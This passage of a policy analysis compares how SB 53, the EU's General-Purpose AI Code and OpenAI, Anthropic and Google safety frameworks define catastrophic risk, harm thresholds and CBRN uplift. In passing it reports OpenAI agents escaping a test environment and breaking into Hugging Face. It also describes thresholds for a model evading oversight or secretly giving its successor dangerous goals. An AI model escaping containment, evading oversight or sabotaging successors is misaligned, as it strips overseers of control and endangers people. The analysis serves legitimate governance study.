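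The 2,000 frauds of $1 million each, which fail California's single-incident test, might count as harmful manipulation under the Code because the model deceives each victim with a personalized lie. The Code's third draft named "large-scale fraud" as an example of manipulation, but the final text dropped the phrase, and 2,000 victims may not amount to a "large population". A signatory could still identify the frauds as a risk to economic security when it searches for systemic risks beyond the four named ones.

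### How the list changed

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the draft's six risks, which included automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as separate entries. The table tracks these and the other main risks through the four versions. "Main list" means the risks the draft itself identified as systemic.

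| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | main list | main list | main list | specified |
| Cyber offence | main list | main list | main list | specified |
| Loss of control | main list | main list, as "loss of human oversight" | main list | specified |
| Manipulation | main list | main list | main list | specified |
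| Automated AI research | main list | part of loss of human oversight | part of loss of control | possible source of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | main list | main list, if illegal | optional list | example for the search |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | question for consultation | additional list | optional list | example for the search |

The consultation on the first draft asked participants which risks to add. The survey form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), had a separate question about AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images, with 500 characters for the answer. The AI Office received 354 responses.

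In the second draft, the chairs published the criteria they had used to choose the listed risks. Some came from Article 3(65), and others described the nature of the harm. A third group covered practical matters, such as whether major international frameworks recognize the risk, whether a model provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether someone has already shown that aspects of it can be assessed. Providers' own work counted as evidence on the last point, which favored risks that large developers already tested for.

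Discrimination passed these tests in December, in a narrowed form. The entry covered only "large-scale illegal discrimination" that results from a model's own tendencies rather than from deliberate misuse. An example is a biased model used in automated decisions about large numbers of people. Three months later the chairs moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes.

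In the third draft, the chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the risks they had removed serious but "better addressed" in the AI Act's rules for AI systems or in the EU's laws on data protection, digital services and digital markets.

Under the third draft, a signatory had to assess any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. Critics were therefore not quite accurate in calling the remaining risks voluntary. But they had good reason to expect that few signatories would assess them, because each signatory decided whether a risk met the condition, and the chairs' own notes referred to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess".

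### The dispute over fundamental rights

Rights groups had objected since the first draft, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) said favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over risks to fundamental rights for which there was already evidence. The third draft drew much wider protest. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* noted that the Code had divided risks into two tiers since the first draft, but argued that the third dramatically limited what developers had to do about human rights.

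*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and 5Rights, said that companies would now select risks, whereas before they had to investigate them. It also said that outside assessors would examine only the selected risks, and that businesses building products on a model would have to deal with any risks its developer had left out.

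The letter also quoted the chairs' published explainer as saying that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the industry frameworks cited in the explainer set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. If the Code took its list from those frameworks, it would have the same omissions.

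Companies' risk categories match the Code's four risks partly by design, because the Code's chairs built on frameworks the companies had already written. A close match is therefore weak evidence that either list is complete.

The legal argument was over the phrase "specific to". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the chairs had read a causal test into the Act. A model first had to be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and each risk then had to result from the capabilities that made it advanced. CDT noted that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. It also cited research showing that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they understood the dialect better, which suggests that at least one kind of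 discrimination grows with capability.

Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act agreed with the critics, and in March 2025 they told the Commission that they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy to be voluntary. They thought the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the providers of those models must assess, and that high-impact capabilities were relevant only to deciding which models are covered.

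The text of the Act contradicts them on this point. Article 3(65) includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in its definition of systemic risk, and a recital can help to interpret an article but can't delete part of it. The chairs were entitled to apply this condition, but they had less basis for assuming that discrimination would generally fail to meet it, since they had listed discrimination as a systemic risk three months earlier under the same definition.

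The other reason, that existing laws already deal with these risks, was even weaker, and CDT responded to it one law at a time. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A product built on a very capable model can fall outside the high-risk categories. Even when the high-risk rules apply, the product's maker has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing information, and it usually can't retrain the model.

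The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies designated as gatekeepers and requires no such assessment. Regulators were still deciding case by case whether data protection law applies to a trained model.

### Objections from Hugging Face and industry

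The model-sharing platform Hugging Face also objected to the list, but it wanted fewer mandatory entries. In its commentary on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face called loss of control "speculative" and argued that automated AI research was not itself a risk, only something that might contribute to one. The chairs adopted something close to the second point when they made automated research part of another entry.

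Hugging Face complained more broadly that the list concentrated on malicious users and remote hazards and missed the most likely cause of large-scale harm, careless commercial deployment. It cited the worldwide computer outage that followed a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. Code written by AI could cause the same kind of failure in critical systems without anyone intending harm. Hugging Face suspected that the chairs had chosen their categories because large developers already used them and would accept them. It proposed grouping risks by how the harm comes about: inappropriate deployment in critical settings, weaknesses in information security at scale, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper.

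Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) argued that, by the third draft, only cyber offence among the Code's four named risks was concrete enough to measure and mitigate. It said there was no scientific consensus on how to assess the other three properly. A large company could produce some related tests anyway, but a small open developer that relied on shared research could not. Hugging Face suggested moving the three to the optional list, at least until a review in two years.

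The point about small developers is fair, although the chairs expected the rules to apply to very few of them. Later events have weakened the judgement about plausibility. In March 2025 Hugging Face described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's platform.

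Industry complained more about the burden of the whole Code than about particular risks. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to provisions that went beyond the Act and would draw on "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. The same reasoning favours a short list of risks. The rights groups' joint letter attributed the cuts to "huge pressure" on the chairs to secure as many signatures as possible.

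### What the final text settled

The final Code kept the four risks and gave the rights groups part of what they wanted. Discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse material did not return to the mandatory list, but a signatory must now draw on these examples when it compiles its own list. Previously they were only for "potential consideration". The chairs also added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples, and "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the capabilities that may be a source of risk.

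The condition about high-impact capabilities remained as the first of the essential characteristics. In a statement issued with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs described it as the core of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and worried that the Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models. They asked the Commission to declare, in its enforcement priorities, that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Under that reading, a signatory could leave out even widespread discrimination in hiring because older models discriminate too.

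A signatory that does so takes a legal risk, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the Act's definition of systemic risk still names fundamental rights.

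## How much harm counts: company thresholds against 50 casualties and $1 billion

California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 51 casualties or just over $1 billion in damage, while the EU's definition of systemic risk gives no figure. The developers had already decided how severe an outcome had to be for their own policies to cover it, and they were mostly thinking of outcomes far worse than 51 casualties. Of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own policies, only OpenAI's gives figures.

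### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" in a footnote. Either thousands of people must be killed or gravely injured, or the economic damage must run to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for economic damage.

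The wider gap for money matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause more financial damage than loss of life. An unsupervised model that did $20 billion of damage in one day would reach 20 times California's threshold but only a tenth of OpenAI's. The two thresholds aren't quite comparable, because "economic damage" is broader than California's "property damage or loss". It would normally include output lost while factories were idle, and perhaps a fall in share prices, which California excludes.

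OpenAI said it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. The bar also helps decide which risks the framework covers. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category", with regular testing and thresholds, only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said Meta's framework partly informed these criteria.

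Some harm that OpenAI calls severe would not be catastrophic in California, even though OpenAI's numbers are much higher, because California counts only the harm from a single incident and OpenAI's definition has no such rule. Suppose a model helps 100 separate groups carry out one poison attack each, and each attack kills 30 people. The 3,000 deaths are severe harm under the Preparedness Framework, but none of the attacks reaches California's threshold. OpenAI does have this kind of harm in mind, since it lists more frequent attacks among the dangers of biological and chemical weapons.

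The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators a year later, sets a much lower threshold. It defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", such as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. Most of this wording comes from the California statute, but OpenAI left out the statute's "serious injury".

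OpenAI's figures alone would not cover the earlier case of a model that releases chlorine gas at a water-treatment plant and seriously injures 60 people without killing anyone. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the figures follow the word "including" and are therefore examples, not limits. OpenAI's introduction also says that "systemic" risks include catastrophic risks under the California law, whose definition covers serious injuries. An employee who worked from OpenAI's definition without looking up the statute could still overlook injuries.

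The definition also joins two legal terms that have little in common. Both of its figures come from California, and the EU sets none. A systemic risk under the AI Act can consist of negative effects on fundamental rights, which nobody would measure in deaths. OpenAI calls both kinds of risk "severe harm", but its Preparedness Framework uses that phrase for thousands of casualties, so 51 deaths would count as severe harm under this definition but not under the Framework.

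OpenAI's newer document uses a lower level of harm than its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't lower the capability thresholds for weapons to match. The upper two of its three weapons tiers repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, and so does the top tier for cyber offence. Either the old thresholds were already low enough to cover a model that could contribute to 51 deaths, or OpenAI is now using thresholds for California that it designed with thousands of deaths in mind.

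The first explanation is plausible for weapons, because someone who can make a nerve agent can use it in a small attack or a large one. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, since a model may need much less ability to cause a $1 billion loss than a $200 billion one. The tier descriptions don't mention deaths or dollar amounts, so we can't tell from them whether the explanation is correct.

### Anthropic's plain meaning

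Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from California's SB 53. According to a footnote, the term has its plain meaning in the policy and refers generally to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Where laws such as SB 53 attach specific thresholds to the term, Anthropic addresses them in separate compliance frameworks.

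If Anthropic concludes under this policy that a model's catastrophic risk is low, that conclusion therefore does not cover the risk of 51 casualties. A model might be very unlikely to destabilize global systems and still have a real chance of helping someone kill 100 people.

Anthropic describes the harm differently for each of its capability thresholds:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, it is a "serious potential for catastrophic damages".
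- For novel ones, it is an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.
- For sabotage by an AI system, it is "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".
- For automated research, it is a threat to international security or a rapid disruption of the global balance of power.

The comparison to COVID-19 is the closest thing to a measurement on this list. The pandemic killed millions of people, which puts Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons far above even OpenAI's "thousands". The sabotage threshold doesn't require immediate harm, only that a disaster becomes more likely later. An AI system that secretly gave its successor dangerous goals might hurt nobody for years, so it would be hard to say at the time how many casualties to count.

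The entry for known weapons is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Few chemical weapons could destabilize global systems, let alone threaten human existence, so reading the footnote literally would exclude most of them from a threshold that explicitly covers them. Anthropic presumably means a lower level of harm here, but the policy doesn't specify how much lower.

The level of harm may also have affected which risks Anthropic kept in its policy. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, but Williams and Freund suggested in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

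A nuclear or cyber risk may be too small to fall under the Responsible Scaling Policy but still large enough to fall under SB 53. Anthropic listed these risks in the compliance framework it announced in December 2025.

### Google's lower tier

Google's document describes two levels of harm, "severe" for its Critical Capability Levels and "significant" for the newer Tracked Capability Levels. Google DeepMind gives no number of deaths or sum of money for either level, and the document's glossary uses both words without defining them.

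The lower tier covers only two kinds of risk, CBRN and a model's capacity for stealth, though Google may add others "as our threat modeling develops". Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have only a critical level.

The two CBRN levels both concern the same kind of help to "low to medium resourced actors" in certain reference scenarios, and they differ mainly in how much harm follows. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the lower level because it starts risk management before the risk becomes severe. But it criticizes Google for not explaining how significant CBRN harm differs from severe CBRN harm in practice, which someone testing a model would need to know. An answer that helps a novice make chlorine gas might lead to five deaths or 500, depending on where the novice released it.

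The stealth level is harder to place on a scale of harm. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Such a loss of control might have trivial or enormous consequences, but Google's glossary classes the harm at all tracked levels as less than severe.

The choice of adjective affects which safeguards Google DeepMind applies. If a model reaches a critical level, the company requires a "safety case", a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A model at a tracked level needs only an assessment of the remaining risk. Google also recommends a specific security standard for each critical level, and aims to inform governments if a model at such a level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It makes no equivalent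 statement for the tracked levels. If an attack with 100 deaths counted only as "significant", Google would apply its lighter tracked-level requirements to a risk that is catastrophic under California law.

The lower tier may be Google's response to SB 53, although Google doesn't give any law as the reason for it. The timing fits, since version 3.1 appeared less than four months after the California law took effect. The tracked level for CBRN also refers to a "material risk" of attacks, and SB 53 uses the same adjective.

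Better evidence suggests that Google had the EU's Code in mind when it revised the document as a whole. Google now identifies risks by considering its models' "characteristics, capabilities, propensities, and affordances", which is very close to the Code's terms for sources of risk.

Google has no lower tier for cyberattacks, which counts against the California explanation. SB 53 sets the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion for cyberattacks as for weapons, so a company adding a lower tier to cover harms of that size would have had reason to include both. Google may think that its word "severe" already covers a $1 billion cyberattack, or it may not have finished the work. An outsider can't tell which, because Google doesn't attach numbers to "severe".

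### One attack under each definition

Suppose a small group with basic laboratory training gets expert-level help from a frontier model, makes a known nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. The attack kills 200 people, seriously injures a few dozen more and does little damage to property. The table shows how an attack of this size would be classified under each text.

| Text | Term | People | Money | Must it be one incident? | The attack that kills 200 |
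|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | catastrophic risk | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | yes | above the level |
| AI Act and the Code | systemic risk | no figure | no figure | no | no level to meet, but signatories must assess CBRN risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | no | below the level |
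| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | systemic risk | includes more than 50 deaths | includes $1 billion in property damage or losses | yes, for these figures | above the level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, general meaning | catastrophic risk | no figure; existential threats, for example | no figure; destabilized global systems, for example | no | below the level |
| Anthropic, the same policy, novel weapons | catastrophic harm | comparable to COVID-19 or worse | comparable to COVID-19 or worse | no | below the level, and not a novel weapon |
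| Google, critical levels | severe harm | no figure | no figure | no | unclear |
| Google, tracked levels | significant but not severe harm | no figure | no figure | no | probably here, if not severe |

The attack's toll is therefore four times California's casualty threshold and perhaps a tenth of OpenAI's original one. Although the attack isn't "severe harm", the group's model would probably still count as High under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That level covers models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing them. The model would probably also meet Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which similarly concerns people with basic technical training.

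The companies' thresholds are set at higher levels of harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion, but their safeguards may still cover a disaster of that smaller size. The difference in figures matters more for risks where a less capable model is enough for the smaller disaster. It also matters when a company decides whether a whole category, such as radiological weapons, needs a threshold.

If the same release had seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody, it would still exceed California's threshold. It would meet neither of the figures in OpenAI's newer document, so OpenAI could include it only through the reference to the statute.

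### From a capability to a number of deaths

To translate a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a nerve agent, into California's figures for casualties and damage, a developer needs a threat model and a probability for each step in it.

The following numbers are invented. Ten groups a year try to make and release a nerve agent. Each has a 1% chance of managing it without the model and a 3% chance with it. The model adds two percentage points for each of ten groups, or 0.2 attacks a year. One attack in four kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and one in 200 reaches 2,000. Then:

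- attacks above California's threshold: 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 more a year, or one every 20 years;
- attacks that reach OpenAI's "severe harm": 0.2 × 1/200 = 0.001 more a year, or one every 1,000 years.

The first risk is surely material. Many people would call the second material too, given how many would die, but the statute does not settle whether it is.

Each of these numbers can change even if the model's capabilities don't. If the developer's safeguards stop nine of the ten groups from getting any help, both rates fall by a factor of ten. If 100 groups try instead of ten, both rise by a factor of ten. A capability threshold can't correspond to a fixed number of deaths, because that number depends mostly on factors outside the model.

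Developers also have to choose whether to measure average harm or the chance of a very bad event. If the average attack in the example causes 75 casualties, the model adds 0.2 × 75 = 15 expected casualties a year, which is well below 50. But California's definition concerns the risk of a single incident with more than 50 casualties, and the model has raised that risk considerably.

Google's critical levels for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This could mean that the average harm must be severe, in which case 15 casualties a year would hardly qualify. It could also mean that severe events become more likely, in which case the model in the example might well reach the level. The second reading seems more natural, but a company could defend the first.

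The developers recognize that risk depends on more than a model's capabilities. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but it doesn't attach those estimates to its published tiers. It says its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

The tests also add uncertainty. OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways of getting results from it. Its routine tests are proxies, so they can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. A developer therefore has to infer a capability from test scores and then a number of casualties from that capability, and both inferences are uncertain.

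Past incidents are a limited guide to how likely a harm is. Google DeepMind considers how often related incidents have happened and how severe they were. But new harms may have no such record, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

The companies also have to decide what to compare the model with. In the example, it is compared with groups that have no model, and Google similarly defines its misuse levels against a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

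That argument is a reasonable way to estimate how much difference one release makes. It fits less well with SB 53, which doesn't let a developer disregard information from its model merely because another company's model would provide it. If five developers each reasoned that the other four already supplied the dangerous help, each could judge its own contribution to be small even though the total risk was large.

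A developer can act on a capability without first estimating how many deaths it could cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company's coming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had tightened its controls and paused some training for two weeks. It cited preliminary evidence about Astra's abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face, whose known damage was far below every level in the table. OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concerned safeguards during training and deployment, not the definition of severe harm.

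### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI each dealt with the difference in definitions by writing a second document. Anthropic wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the measures that matter most for the risks it prioritizes. It accepts that the policy may meet some legal requirements, but doesn't want to expand it "to address every obligation we face". When it announced the compliance framework, Anthropic described the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

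OpenAI's reasons are similar. The Preparedness Framework is meant partly to advance the science of managing severe risks, and OpenAI wants to be free to use its own definition of catastrophic risk in it. The company can also apply this voluntary framework to a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, because the framework, unlike the legal definitions, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into training a model.

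By contrast, the GovAI researcher thought the second documents unnecessary. Google's framework does cover two levels of harm in a single text. OpenAI's tiers use nearly the same thresholds for weapons in both of its documents, so the company could presumably have stated them once, next to the two definitions of harm.

The reporting also overlaps. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires regular Risk Reports on its models. Williams and Freund found that the contents of these reports appear broadly consistent with what is expected in California's quarterly summaries and the Code's model reports. If the same evidence serves the voluntary policy and both sets of rules, it is less clear that separate policies are needed.

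A more serious objection is that SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework presumably doesn't extend to promises a company makes in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic had praised the law for stopping companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments, but it left its best-known commitments outside that protection by naming a different document as its compliance framework.

Two months later, Anthropic dropped one of them. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 removed this commitment, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. The old commitment had also contained an exception in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. Even if the policy had been the company's SB 53 framework, the law would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published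 it with a justification within 30 days, which is more or less what it did. The case is therefore weaker evidence against keeping separate documents than it first appears.

The best reply to the objection about enforcement is that companies would promise less if a state could sue them over every promise. A lawyer reviewing the Responsible Scaling Policy as a legal filing would have good reason to remove its more ambitious goals or add "where appropriate" to each of them. Google's single document has a lot of language like this. The GovAI researcher criticized it for relying on internal judgement, having limited external accountability, and not explaining who can block a release. This fits the worry about lawyers but doesn't prove it, because a company can write vaguely without legal pressure.

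Companies can justify keeping some promises out of the legal document, but they should still explain how the two documents fit together. A company with two frameworks could print both definitions of harm side by side and state which of its thresholds and safeguards apply at 50 casualties and which apply only at several thousand. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the definitions differ, and OpenAI warns in its introduction that they may. Google has only one document, so it avoids giving the same word two meanings, but its readers can't tell where 50 casualties would fall between "significant" and "severe".

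## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The laws and the company documents match most closely on CBRN weapons. California's list, the Code and every framework in the first table above include them in some form, but the texts differ on what kind of help counts, who receives it and what a tester should compare it with. The companies have also done much less about nuclear and radiological weapons than about chemical and biological ones.

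### What kind of help counts

California's test is "expert-level assistance" in the "creation or release" of a weapon. The Code's is broader and covers enabling attacks or accidents. The companies' thresholds describe a person and what a model would let that person do:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | anyone, including experts | gives minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
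| OpenAI, Tier 2 | novices with a basic relevant technical background | enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | experts, or nobody | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Google, tracked level | actors with low to medium resources | creates a material risk of CBRN attacks with significant but not severe harm |
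| Google, critical level | actors with low to medium resources | adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, known weapons ("CB-1") | people with a basic technical background | significantly helps them make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, novel weapons ("CB-2") | a well-resourced team | replaces a world-leading specialist in designing and deploying a new agent |

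Suppose a group steals a finished chemical weapon and asks a model only how to release it. California's definition covers this case because help with release is enough. Google DeepMind's CBRN domain also covers it, since it includes the "execution" of a threat. But OpenAI's Tier 2 refers to enabling novices to "create" threats, and Anthropic refers to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, which seems to require help with both stages. A model that gives good advice on release can probably help with production too. If so, tests of its ability to help with production would catch it, though this is a guess and the wording doesn't guarantee it.

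The thresholds cover accidents less well than attacks. OpenAI includes "attacks or accidents" in its definition of CBRN risk, but all three of its tiers concern threats or weapons, and Google DeepMind treats CBRN as a form of misuse by "threat actors". If a university laboratory follows a model's bad advice and lets a pathogen escape, it has not misused the model. Such accidents may even be more likely below a capability threshold than above it, because a weaker model is more likely to give bad advice.

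### Who is helped

SB 53 doesn't specify who must receive the expert-level assistance. OpenAI and Anthropic both divide the risk between novices who make known weapons and experts who make new ones, which leaves out experts who make known weapons. If a model helped an experienced chemist produce a known agent much faster, the help could count as expert-level under SB 53 and as increasing the impact an attacker can achieve under the Code. In OpenAI's tiers, experts receive "minor uplift" in Tier 1, are absent from Tier 2, and develop novel threats in Tier 3. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons arguably includes the chemist, who has at least a basic technical background, but it was plainly written with less skilled people in mind.

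Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is unusually specific. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from the design of the agent to its use.

A model can be a great help without being able to replace a specialist. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the threshold for known weapons but, "with some uncertainty", not the one for novel weapons. It had reached the same two conclusions about the previous model, Mythos 5, but also thought that without safeguards that model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both laws are concerned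 with that kind of uplift, whether or not the model could replace a specialist.

Before May 2026, the threshold was closer to the laws. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to company policies, describes the earlier version as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification and believes that its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would apply equally well to the new one. That may be true of those models, but assisting a team is easier than replacing the specialist it lacks, and a model like Mythos 5 seems more likely to meet the old threshold than the new one.

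Since Anthropic already applies safeguards to models that reach the lower threshold, the upper one mainly affects how strong those safeguards should be. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against "opportunistic theft" of a model. For novel ones, it recommends security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth level on a scale from the research organization RAND. It recommends this for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone.

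Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead of their skill, and has no CBRN level for well-resourced people. This also affects its security advice. For a model at the critical level, it recommends "Security level 2+", which is RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It does so partly because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. This reasoning is sensible for those people, but a state weapons programme might gain less from the model and be much better at stealing it.

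### The baseline

To measure uplift, a tester has to decide what people could have done without the model. California's exclusion for public information serves as one such baseline, and the companies chose three others. The table shows how each baseline would treat two kinds of help: a method first published in a scientific journal in 2024, and advice that no website offers but a chatbot could already give in 2023.

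| Text | Baseline | Method published in 2024 | Advice available from a 2023 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | public sources other than foundation models | does not count, if substantially similar | counts |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | unclear | counts |
| Google, both levels | a world without generative AI | does not count | counts |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | the best AI models of 2023 | does not count | does not count |
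| Anthropic, known weapons | none stated | unclear | unclear |

OpenAI's entry is unclear because "tools available in 2021" could mean a 2021 search engine searching today's internet, or the internet as it was in 2021. On the second reading, OpenAI would count help that California excludes. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons has the opposite effect, excluding help that California would count. A footnote gives the baseline as an example, "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so Anthropic would not count help that those models could already give. The practical difference is probably small, since the models of 2023 were a long way from replacing a leading weapons specialist.

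A baseline with a fixed date lets a company measure the uplift that accumulates across models. If it compared each model only with the one before, it could release ten models in a row that each helped a little more and never find significant uplift. But a fixed baseline gets harder to test every year, as fewer people remember how to work without AI and search engines build it into their results.

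California's rule differs from all the others in a more basic way, because its exclusion concerns information, while the companies' baselines concern what people can achieve. OpenAI's examples for Tier 1, the lowest tier, include "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. A novice would probably consider a person who gave this help an expert. OpenAI can place it in the lowest tier because the tier's description requires that the model give little advantage over public sources. Whether California would also disregard it depends on how a court reads "substantially similar".

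### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most evidence on uplift comes from written tests, on which models have outscored experts. But to decide whether its model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, a developer needs to know what a beginner can do with the model in a laboratory, which test scores don't show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to measure this.

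The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The first group's conditions were therefore close to Google's baseline, a world without generative AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group.

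The participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

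The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The models seemed to help with some of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

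The low completion rates make the main result hard to interpret. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The data are therefore consistent with models doing anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

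To see what this could mean under California's definition, we can apply the ratio to the invented example in the section on levels of harm, in which ten groups a year each have a 1% chance of an attack without a model, and one attack in four injures or kills more than 50 people. (The example concerned a nerve agent and the trial concerned biology, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

- At a ratio of 1.32, the model adds 10 × 0.32% × 1/4 = 0.008 such attacks a year, or one every 125 years.
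- At 2.35, the top of the range, it adds 10 × 1.35% × 1/4 ≈ 0.034 a year, or one every 30 years.
- At 0.69, it prevents some attacks.

The trial's finding of "no significant difference" describes the strength of the evidence, but SB 53 concerns the size of the risk. A developer could therefore cite the trial as evidence that its model made no material contribution, and a critic could cite it as consistent with a large one. The statute also concerns contributions to a particular incident, and a model could be decisive for one group even if models made little difference to the average beginner.

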